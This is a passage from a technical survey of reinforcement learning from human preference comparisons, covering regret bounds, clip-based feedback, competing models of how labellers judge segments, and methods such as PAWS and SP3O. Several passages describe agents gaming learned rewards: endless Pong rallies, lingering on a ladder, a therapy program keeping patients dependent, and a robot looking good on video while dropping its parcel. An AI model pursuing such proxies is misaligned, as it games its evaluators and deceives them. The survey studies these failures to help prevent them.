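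The learner is given the features but not the weights. In the first version of the algorithm it is also given the transition probabilities, so it can calculate the average features of any policy without running it. In each round it estimates the weights from the answers so far and discards every policy that another policy beats by more than the uncertainty in that estimate. It then chooses two policies from the rest whose comparison should reduce that uncertainty most, and runs both.

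The total shortfall then grows in proportion to d√T, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the features and weights. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Under Tsuchiya and colleagues' bound for state-wise comparisons, which allows preferences to change arbitrarily, halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues' bound does not depend on the number of states and actions unless the transition probabilities are unknown and the learner must estimate them from its runs. Even then, the shortfall grows with √T.

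This generality makes the best policy hard to compute. If the utility depends on history, the best policy may have to remember everything that has happened, and the number of such policies is enormous. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls the approach computationally infeasible. Other papers have nevertheless built on the proof. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) derives a slightly looser version of the bound for a method that corrects a faulty reward function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) also allows the utility to depend on history, and extends the analysis to several sources of preferences that deviate from the true ones by a limited total amount.

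Agnihotri and colleagues change the goal to finding a good final policy, regardless of how well the agent performs while learning. Their algorithm, PSPL, returns to additive utilities and starts from an existing set of comparisons by a labeller of limited competence. Two numbers describe that competence: how consistently the labeller follows their own opinion, and how close that opinion is to the true reward. PSPL uses these comparisons to form its prior distribution, draws pairs of policies to compare much as Novoseller's algorithm does, and then outputs the best policy under its most probable model.

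The bound on the final policy's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of new comparisons. The bound is also smaller when the initial comparisons already make it likely that the agent can find a nearly optimal policy. In the experiments, knowing the labeller's competence substantially improved the result, and a more competent labeller improved it further.

Two other results from 2025 concern how much harder it is to learn from judgements of complete runs than from more detailed feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses an agent that sees only the total reward of each run, then one that sees only which of two runs is better. The guarantee on how many runs the agent needs has the same form in both cases.

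*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) considers an agent that learns from a fixed collection of comparisons. Most earlier bounds depended on how well the collection covers complete trajectories, while the new bound depends on how well it covers pairs of states and actions. A map with 20 successive junctions and two exits at each has over a million complete trajectories but only 40 state-action pairs. Credit assignment therefore need not require data on every combination of steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also considers a fixed collection of comparisons, and gives an algorithm that differs from its counterpart for numerical returns only in how it fits the reward model.

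### Short runs from a chosen state

Complete runs can take a long time to watch. In one standard task, an agent has to balance a bicycle for 30,000 steps. So in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed the labeller two short runs of K steps that began in the same state. That state could be anywhere in the task because their simulator could start from any state.

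They assumed that the labeller has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that looks more like it. To compare a run with the target policy, the algorithm imagines what that policy would do from the same starting state and measures the distance between the two sequences at each step. If d(τ, θ) is the expected total distance between run τ and the behaviour of a policy with parameters θ, the probability of preferring the first run is

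P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the labeller makes mistakes. The algorithm starts with a broad distribution over θ and, after each answer, raises the probability of the policies that would have made the answer likely. It therefore needs no utility for each step.

Wilson and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions. One method draws two policies from the current distribution and uses them in a question only if they behave differently when started from the chosen state. Another generates many possible questions and selects the one whose answer is expected to change the distribution most. The baseline uses random pairs of policies.

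The experiments tested these methods on swinging up a two-link robot, driving a car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and riding the bicycle. Runs lasted 10 to 20 steps in the first three tasks and 300 in the last, which is only a few seconds of riding. The algorithm learned the target policy in all four tasks. In the car task, 50 questions chosen for their expected effect were more useful than 500 random ones. For the two-link robot, 25 random questions were enough, which left little room for improvement.

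In the bicycle task, the bicycle falls from most starting positions whatever the rider does, so runs under good and bad policies look alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore started runs only from positions close to balance. The agent's actions must be able to affect the outcome from the start state, and choosing such a state requires knowledge of the task.

A program, rather than people, answered the questions in these experiments. It knew the target policy and used the formula that the algorithm assumed. Another weakness, which Wirth and colleagues point out, is that the simple geometric distance Wilson's group used is hard to apply when a state has many dimensions, as an image does.

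### Clips from anywhere in a run

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dropped the requirement of a common start state. They recorded the agent's ordinary runs, cut clips of one to two seconds from them, and asked people to compare the clips. Three processes ran at the same time:

- The agent acted in the environment and adjusted its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
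- A person compared pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour.
- A neural network adjusted its predicted reward for each step to fit all the comparisons so far.

Christiano and colleagues applied the logistic formula to the sum of the network's predicted rewards within each clip, instead of the return. They also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the difference between the sums. They trained three networks on different samples of the answers and asked mainly about pairs on which the networks disagreed. Labellers could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

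Contractors supplied most of the human comparisons, working from a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took three to five seconds to answer each comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually only slightly less effective than error-free computed answers, which nearly matched training on the true reward |
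| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games; better than training on the true reward in Enduro, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | Learned for much of the run, with confusion when the background changed |

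The last three tasks had no reward function, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves. For the standard tasks, each result with human answers came from a single training run, so small differences between human and computed answers mean little. In some cases people's answers worked better than the built-in reward. In a task with a four-legged robot, the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this guided the robot better than the original reward's bonus for standing. In the racing game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while the game gave no points until the agent had passed a car.

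Earlier work by Akrour's group asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They also tested single frames on the simulated robot tasks, and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips gave the network more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which answering time grew in this way.

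Asking for comparisons throughout training was also important. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the network learned only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the omissions. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

Short clips thus made it affordable to use human comparisons for tasks much harder than those of earlier methods.

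### What a cut removes and what it adds

A clip does not show how the agent reached the clip's first state. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to ignore whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a higher level, and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". If the agent was already dead when a clip began, contractors were to treat the clip as average play. A clip also does not show what happens next, so it may end just before an action helps the agent or causes an accident. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert were confusing and hard to evaluate, which may explain the failure in that game.

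Following these instructions meant judging clips by what happens in each step, not by the history or the future, as the additive model requires. The experiments show that people given such instructions can train an agent successfully, but not that people would judge clips this way without being told to.

Clips from different parts of a run usually begin in different states, a case that Wirth and colleagues thought no algorithm could handle. But if labellers judge only what they see, different starting points help with credit assignment. In complete runs, the robot always makes the three moves on the road together, so comparing those runs can't separate the moves' utilities. Suppose a labeller instead compares a clip of the moves J→R→R2 with a clip of R→R2→goal. Both clips include the move from R to R2, so its utility cancels. If the labeller prefers the second clip, the algorithm learns that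 the last move is worth more than the first.

Most methods also cut clips to equal lengths. In two moves, the robot can cross the bridge and reach the goal, for a total of 9. On the road, the first two moves take it only as far as R2, for a total of −2. The clips differ by 11, although the complete runs differ by only 1. This does not mislead the algorithm if it also receives clips from the end of the road, which show that reaching the goal that way is just as valuable. But if most clips come from the beginning of runs, the algorithm has little evidence about the moves that earn the reward.

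Equal lengths also remove a clue about the task. Many simulated robot tasks end when the robot falls over, so the length of a run partly indicates how well it went. Christiano and colleagues replaced such endings with a penalty, or hid them from the agent, so that it learned only from the comparisons.

### How methods of 2026 use segments

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws segments uniformly from whole runs and fits a reward model using the summed reward within each segment. Its agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and uses these predictions to plan towards behaviour that looks rewarding or informative. To choose which segments to show, it searches all its past experience for pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. A program with access to the true reward compared the pairs. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent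 succeeded earlier than competing methods in most tasks.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit assignment. Most methods fit utilities to comparisons of whole segments, but then train the policy on the utilities of single steps. The comparisons constrain only the sum over each segment, so a model can rank segments well while giving poor values to individual steps. In the road example, the step utilities (−1, −1, 10) and (8, 0, 0) both sum to 8, so they fit a comparison of the whole sequence equally well, but they give the policy very different training signals for the first move.

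PAWS stands for "preference learning with advantage-weighted segments". An action's advantage is its long-term value minus the value the policy expects from that state. PAWS fits an advantage A(s, a) to the comparisons by the logistic formula, using the sum over each segment, A(τ). It then gives every segment a weight

w(τ) ∝ exp(A(τ)/λ)

and trains the policy to imitate all the actions in the data, each weighted by the segment it belongs to. Every action in a segment thus receives the same weight, and the algorithm never has to ask how the total divides among the steps.

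The constant λ controls how selective the imitation is. A segment with a total advantage of 2 gets about 7 times the weight of a segment with a total of 0 when λ is 1, and about 55 times when λ is 0.5. PAWS sets λ automatically so that a chosen share of the data has a real influence on the policy. With 500 comparisons and a share of 10%, that means the segments from about 50 comparisons.

Taranovic and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, using 64-step segments from four policies that ranged from poor to good. A well-trained policy supplied the answers. To isolate the effect of weighting whole segments, they also trained policies with the same kind of advantage function but weighted each action by its own advantage. The table gives average success rates with the function built as a simple neural network and as a Transformer, which can take a whole segment into account.

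| Comparisons | Simple network, segment weights | Simple network, step weights | Transformer, segment weights | Transformer, step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 40% | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 67% | 78% | 63% |

The best competing method, which learns a reward with a Transformer, reached 50% with 50 comparisons and 74% with 500, so PAWS had little advantage over it with only 50 comparisons. Plain imitation of all the data reached 46% and 57%. On four walking and running tasks, at least one of the two versions of PAWS had the highest average return with either number of comparisons.

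With segments of one step, the two kinds of weight are identical. As segments grew to about 16 steps, performance fell sharply with step weights but stayed much more stable with segment weights. In another test, the researchers trained the advantage function on segments of 64 steps, then cut those segments into shorter pieces to train the policy. The success rate fell from 78.2% with the full length to 75.8% with 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

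These results are consistent with the theoretical finding that comparisons of whole sequences can be enough to learn about single steps. That guarantee concerns how the amount of data needed grows with the task, and a few hundred comparisons may still leave a neural network with unreliable values for single steps. Even with segment weights, the learned policies' rankings of segments agreed only weakly with the expert policy's, with a rank correlation of 0.22 (1 would be perfect agreement). With step weights, the correlation was 0.05.

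PAWS mostly avoids credit assignment, so if a segment contains one excellent action and several bad ones, the policy learns to imitate all of them equally. The test data suited this approach because each segment came from a single policy and its quality was fairly steady. Other researchers create poor behaviour by adding random noise to individual actions of a good policy, and Taranovic and colleagues expect that step weights would probably work better on such data.

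The answers in the main experiments also suited PAWS, because the program that generated them ranked segments by the same quantity that PAWS fits. It chose segments whose actions were more probable under the well-trained policy, and for the type of policy used, these probabilities correspond to advantages. Taranovic and colleagues also asked ten people to compare 50 pairs of segments for each of two tasks. In the door-opening task, the version of PAWS with the simple network succeeded 86% of the time, against 77% for the best competing method. In the button-pressing task, the better version of PAWS succeeded 57% of the time and the best competitor 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

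## What a judgement about a segment is based on

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events in a segment, while the program that answered most of the questions for PAWS judged how good the actions were. Two such labellers can give opposite answers about the same pair of segments. The algorithm receives only the answers, so it needs a preference model that specifies which property of a segment the labeller compares.

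### Three preference models

The three main models share the logistic formula, but replace the return of a trajectory with a score for each segment. They differ in how they calculate the score. For a segment that runs from state s₀ to state s_T, with action aₜ and reward rₜ at step t, the scores are:

| Model | Score | What the labeller has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ rₜ | The reward for each step |
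| Regret | −Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] | The best possible behaviour from each state |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ rₜ + V(s_T) | The reward for each step; expectations about the rest may be wrong |

Here V\*(s) is the value of state s under optimal behaviour, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. V(s_T), without the star, is the return the labeller expects after the last state.

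Researchers usually assume that people judge a segment by its partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret instead, because partial return ignores how good the situation is when a segment starts and ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed bootstrapped return so that an algorithm could learn from people with mistaken expectations.

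The next table shows the models applied to single moves in the junction example, for a labeller who knows the map and expects optimal behaviour. The regret column gives the regret itself, so lower numbers are better there.

| Move | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| J to B (onto the bridge) | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| J to R (onto the road) | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| R2 to the goal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
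| B to the river | −20 | 0 | −20 |

The two moves from J have the same partial return, but the road scores 2 points higher under the other models. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clips, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

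Regret measures the quality of decisions, not luck. The fall from B has a regret of 0, because the robot had no choice by then. A labeller who judged strictly by regret would therefore prefer a clip of the robot falling into the river to a clip of it driving onto the bridge. The partial return and bootstrapped return of the fall are both very low.

Good luck has the opposite effect. Suppose one clip shows the robot crossing the bridge to the goal and another shows it taking the road from J through R to R2. The bridge clip has the higher partial return (9 to −2) and the higher bootstrapped return (9 to 8). But the road clip has 2 points less regret, because the decision to cross was poor even though it turned out well. Knox and colleagues compare the crossing to buying a winning lottery ticket. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training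 and how the question is asked.

Bootstrapped return also depends on where a clip starts. The last move to the goal scores 10 and the move from J to R scores 8, although each is the best move available and both have the same regret.

If nothing depends on chance, the values of the intermediate states cancel and regret simplifies to

V\*(s₀) − [Σ rₜ + V\*(s_T)].

If the labeller's expectations are correct, this is the value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return, so the two models rank clips from the same starting state identically. If both clips also run to the end of the task, no reward remains to be earned, and partial return gives the same ranking too. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips and for tasks that involve luck.

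### How well the models fit human answers

Knox and colleagues compared partial return and regret using preferences from people recruited online. The task was a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50; either ends the run. Each move loses 1 point on an ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers expressed the points as dollars and told people to maximise the van's profit. People practised on several maps, played the actual task twice, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding those who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

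The study first tested whether people care about anything besides the points earned in a clip, called its partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 for the two partial-return differences with enough data to test, so partial return alone could not explain people's preferences.

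The researchers then measured how well each model predicted answers that they had not used to fit it. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to people's answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

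The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because people could also answer "same", and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

The difference mattered more when the researchers used the answers to learn a reward function. They split the data into parts of equal size and trained on each part separately. When each part had about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. When each had between about 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. The partial return model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model produced policies worse than moving at random.

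The study covers one small game, and the researchers had taught people its rewards. Outside such an experiment, the labeller's rewards are unknown, so nobody can calculate a clip's regret to check the model. The game was also deterministic, so nobody can tell from the data whether people were judging the van's decisions or its results and prospects. But the researchers had designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route. Regret predicted the answers better even though people probably could not calculate it exactly.

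### Training people to fit the model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people, a researcher can try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- They displayed the partial return or the regret of each clip next to it. This is possible only if the researcher already knows the rewards.
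- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback. In a follow-up, people learned the method in the delivery game and then applied it to a space game with different rewards.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

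The table shows how many answers each model predicted correctly if it always picked the clip with the better score.

| Method | Partial return, control group | Partial return, influenced group | Regret, control group | Regret, influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
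| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the methods meant to encourage partial return moved people towards it. Displaying regret or training people to use it in the same game moved them towards regret, but the other two attempts to encourage regret had no clear effect, possibly because people already tended to judge by it. In every control group, regret predicted more answers than partial return did, which supports the earlier study, although much the same team ran both. People who had learned to judge by regret rated their agreement with the method 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among those who had learned to judge by partial return.

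In the follow-up with the space game, people trained to calculate regret also found it harder to concentrate than those trained to calculate partial return, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to estimate regret by intuition rather than calculate it.

In most cases the influenced answers also led to better reward functions. One exception was training people to use partial return in the same game. Their answers fitted the model much better than the control group's but produced worse reward functions. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what can be learned from partial-return comparisons. Getting people to answer as a model predicts therefore helps only if those answers contain the information the algorithm needs.

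These experiments were small, with only 9 or 10 people in each group except in the test that displayed the quantities. The researchers excluded many participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. They removed 33 of 60 people from the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

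The training for regret taught people to choose the clip with the "biggest possible final score", not to evaluate decisions. That score is the points so far plus the most the van could still earn, which is the bootstrapped return with correct expectations. It ranks clips in the same order as regret here because both clips began in the same place and the game involved no chance.

One further experiment did separate regret from the change in expected return, which is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, with both calculated under optimal behaviour. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, which was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Asking about "better decision-making" did not move people significantly towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did, although the researchers had meant it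 to encourage judgements by results and prospects. Small changes in wording can thus affect what people judge, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict how.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery, for example, people judging outcomes would say that winning is better than losing, while people judging decisions would say that buying the ticket was a mistake.

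### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most algorithms assume people judge segments by partial return, even though the evidence so far favours regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if an algorithm makes this assumption and people actually judge by regret.

The algorithm searches for one number per move such that the sums over clips fit people's answers. If people judge by regret, these numbers are the optimal advantages, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). The algorithm then passes them to an ordinary reinforcement learning method as if they were rewards.

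For the robot, driving onto the bridge has an advantage of −2 and every other move in the original example has an advantage of 0. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards gets a total of −2 for the bridge and 0 for the road, so it correctly takes the road. This works in general because the best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and the others have negative advantages. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and the agent gets it only by choosing a best action every time.

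The mistake can even speed up learning, because the agent finds out whether a move was good immediately rather than at the end of the run. In simulations, agents trained on learned advantages needed less experience than agents trained on the true rewards. This may explain why methods based on partial return work well even though they describe people's preferences poorly. Knox and colleagues interpret the fine-tuning of language models in a similar way.

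But advantages apply only to the map on which people judged them. Suppose someone adds railings to the bridge, so that the robot can no longer fall. Under the true rewards, the bridge is now worth 9 and the road 8, so the robot should switch to the bridge, but the old advantages still penalise the bridge by 2.

Errors in the learned numbers are a more immediate problem. When all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every move changes no comparison, so the data do not determine the constant. Suppose the robot can also wait at J for a reward of −1, which gives waiting an advantage of −1. If the algorithm overestimates every move's advantage by 1.5, waiting appears to earn 0.5 each time. The robot can collect this indefinitely, while the road appears to earn only 4.5 in total before the run ends, so the robot never leaves J.

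Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent that treats learned advantages as rewards would avoid ending the run if the advantages in any loop had a positive total, and would try to end it if every loop had a negative total. A loop is a sequence of moves that returns to the state where it began. They ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing this agent with one that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the prediction was right in 73 of them.

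A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of a run, with imaginary steps that have zero reward, which gives the algorithm a fixed zero point. In the simulations, this brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0 and usually improved performance, but some bias remained. If people do judge by regret, it is simpler to take the action with the highest learned advantage and skip the second stage of training. A constant error then doesn't change which action is chosen, since it affects every action equally.

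### Mistaking value for reward

The results can be much worse if people judge by bootstrapped return, which includes what they expect to happen after the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers an algorithm that assumes they judge by partial return instead. The algorithm may then reward the agent for being in a promising position, although people value that position only for what it leads to.

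Their example has three states:

- a common state, with reward 0, where the agent spends most of its time;
- an instrumental goal, with reward −1, which the agent must pass through;
- a terminal goal, with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

An agent trying to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns 0.97 per step on average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

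Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 5 instead of −1. Staying there appears to earn 5 per step, and moving on only about 1, because the agent then spends so long in the common state. So the agent stays, even though the learned reward is 20 times larger at the terminal goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how such a mixture can arise. An algorithm that assumes partial return and gives each state one reward learns the labeller's value function plus a constant if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

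The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely reach states with high reward but can easily remain in states that are merely promising. Marklund and colleagues cite 2018 experiments with Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical therapy program for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the program learns to value short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion, it may keep producing them and never help the patient progress to longer ones, since a cured patient would stop using it.

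An agent rewarded by value is rewarded again for every step it spends in a good position, so it has an incentive to linger there. Using advantages as the reward removes this incentive if the algorithm learns them exactly, because even the best action then earns 0.

The labellers in the two analyses may nevertheless give identical answers, because regret and bootstrapped return always favour the same clip if both clips start in the same state and nothing depends on chance. What the algorithm learns then depends on its design. An algorithm that assigns one reward to each state can fit the answers only by learning the states' values, while one that assigns a reward to each action in each state can learn the advantages, though comparisons within a state determine them only up to a constant for that state. Better knowledge of how people judge would therefore not be enough to predict whether a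 method is safe.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Assuming regret can lead an algorithm to learn the wrong rewards when labellers are mistaken about the task. Suppose the labeller wrongly believes that the bridge is safe. They expect a return of 10 from B instead of 7, so they value the bridge at 9 and the road at 8, and prefer the bridge. An algorithm that assumes regret and knows the true map has to find rewards that make the bridge the better choice on that map. It could assign the move onto the bridge a reward of +2 instead of −1. The robot would then cross the bridge because the algorithm had mistaken the labeller's false belief for a goal.

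Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by having the algorithm learn two functions, the rewards r and the labeller's expectations V. It can then attribute the preference for the bridge to a high V(B) and leave the reward for the move at −1.

The algorithm needs suitable comparisons to separate the two. Suppose the labeller compares the robot's trip from J over the bridge to the goal with the second half of that trip, from B to the goal. Both clips end at the goal, so the labeller's expectations cancel, as does the reward for the move from B to the goal, which both clips contain. Only the reward for moving from J to B remains, so the labeller prefers the shorter clip by 1 point, whatever they believe about the bridge. Once the algorithm has learned the other rewards in the same way, it can discard V and plan with the true map, which leads the robot to take the road.

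If every clip contains a single move and outcomes are certain, it is impossible to separate the reward from the expectation that follows it. A reward of −1 followed by an expectation of 7 fits the answers as well as a reward of 6 followed by an expectation of 0, because both add up to 6.

Marklund and Van Roy support the model with a theorem based on two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the labeller's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the labeller compares two clips by imagining how each would continue under the same policy and laws of motion. If both axioms hold, a pair of functions r and V describes the labeller's preferences between clips, and in any such pair, r also describes their preferences between complete futures. The imagined policy and laws of motion need not be correct.

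In a simulation, two artificial labellers had the goal of getting a robot to the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly assumed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Their answers differed, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 cells, but the algorithm learned each cell separately, and the researchers had made the test harder by removing pairs of clips that ended in the same cell, because such pairs speed up learning. Learning was slower when the labellers' expectations varied more between cells.

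No people took part in this test, so the argument depends on whether the axioms describe real labellers. The second axiom is more doubtful. It requires the labeller's expectations to depend only on the last state, but someone who has just watched a robot drive badly may expect it to keep driving badly. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to labellers who revise their beliefs about the environment while watching. The axiom also requires the labeller to believe that nothing in the clip affects the distant future. That is reasonable if every run ends the same way, but not if a mistake could leave the robot permanently worse off.

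The theorem also assumes that people judge by results and prospects. Marklund and Van Roy compared what happens under other assumptions. In the table, "yes" means that unlimited answers would give the algorithm a reward function that reflects the labeller's goals, and "no" means that they might not. For the rows on regret, the algorithm knows the true laws of motion.

| How the labeller judges | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
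|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, correct or mistaken beliefs | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table. It includes partial return as the special case where the labeller expects no reward after the clip. But like the other assumptions, it fails when a labeller judges decisions by mistaken beliefs. The human experiments have not ruled out such labellers, and people are most likely to have mistaken beliefs in the difficult tasks the model was designed for.

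### Expecting the current policy to continue

*SP3O*, published in August 2026, instead assumes that labellers expect the robot to carry on behaving as it does on the screen. Judging a segment this way requires less knowledge than judging it by regret, because a labeller can extrapolate from the behaviour they see without knowing the best policy.

The score of a segment with L state-action pairs is

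Σ γᵏ⁻¹ r(sₖ, aₖ), summed over the first L − 1 pairs, plus γᴸ⁻¹ [Q^π(s_L, a_L) + ξ].

Here γ is the discount factor, Q^π(s_L, a_L) is the expected return from the last action onwards under the policy π that produced the clips, and ξ is the labeller's forecasting error, which may be systematic but cannot exceed a fixed limit.

At the dock, for example, a labeller who expects the robot to keep taking the bridge prefers the ferry, but driving to J has lower regret. As in preference-based policy iteration, such answers go out of date when the policy changes, so the algorithm collects new ones whenever it starts generating clips with a new policy.

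SP3O learns no reward function. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the current policy and cuts the runs into segments of equal length that do not overlap.
2. It draws pairs of segments at random, giving less weight to later ones because of discounting.
3. It asks for several judgements of each pair and converts the share of votes into a difference in score. If 73% prefer the first segment, for example, the difference is 1.
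4. It makes the actions in the better segments more probable, limiting how far the policy can move in one update.

The segments in a pair may start in different states. This adds noise, because a segment that starts near the goal tends to score well whatever the robot does. However, the starting state does not depend on the actions that follow, so its influence should average out over many pairs. SP3O proves that learning from segments improves the policy in the same direction as learning from the full task, up to a scaling factor.

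They also derive a trade-off in segment length. The formula multiplies the labeller's forecasting error by γᴸ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.99 the error keeps 91% of its size in a 10-step segment but only 37% in a 100-step one. Longer segments therefore depend less on the forecast. But the algorithm has to correct for the difference between the policy that produced the segments and the one it is training, which it does by multiplying together a ratio of probabilities for every step. Over a long segment, small differences between the policies can make this product very large or very small.

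In tests on simulated robots and a language model, SP3O beat three other methods that learn without a reward model in most settings, and its lead grew with the length of the task. Segments that were too short or too long gave worse results. These tests support the algorithm, but they do not show that people expect the current policy to continue. In the model's motivating example, a labeller prefers a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, which regret also predicts.

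### When a clip does not show everything

All these models calculate a clip's score from the true states and actions, but a labeller sees only a video. This may give the agent an incentive to make the visible part of its behaviour look good even if the rest is not good. Marklund and Van Roy cite 2024 work on this problem by Leon Lang and colleagues.

Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel, but the video shows only where the robot is and not what it is carrying. If it drives faster without the parcel, the labeller will prefer clips in which it has dropped the parcel. The algorithm fits these answers using the full state, including whether the parcel is on board, so it may treat the parcel's absence as something the labeller prefers.

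Learning the labeller's expectations separately does not solve this problem, because the labeller has a false belief about what happened during the clip, and bootstrapped return only allows for false beliefs about what happens after it. Marklund and Van Roy suggested combining their model with the work of Lang's group as future research. *SP3O*'s model, from two years later, has the same gap. It allows for errors in the labeller's forecast but assumes that the labeller correctly perceives the rewards inside the clip.

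## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the task

Even a labeller who sees everything and answers exactly as the preference model predicts may not give the algorithm enough information to find the best behaviour. Two reward functions can lead to the same answers but different best behaviour, and more questions of the same kind will not distinguish them.

Knox and colleagues turned this into a test for preference models. Suppose a labeller who follows the model compares every pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times, and the algorithm finds a reward function that fits the answers as well as possible. The model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every such reward function has the same optimal policies as the labeller's own, even if the rewards differ.

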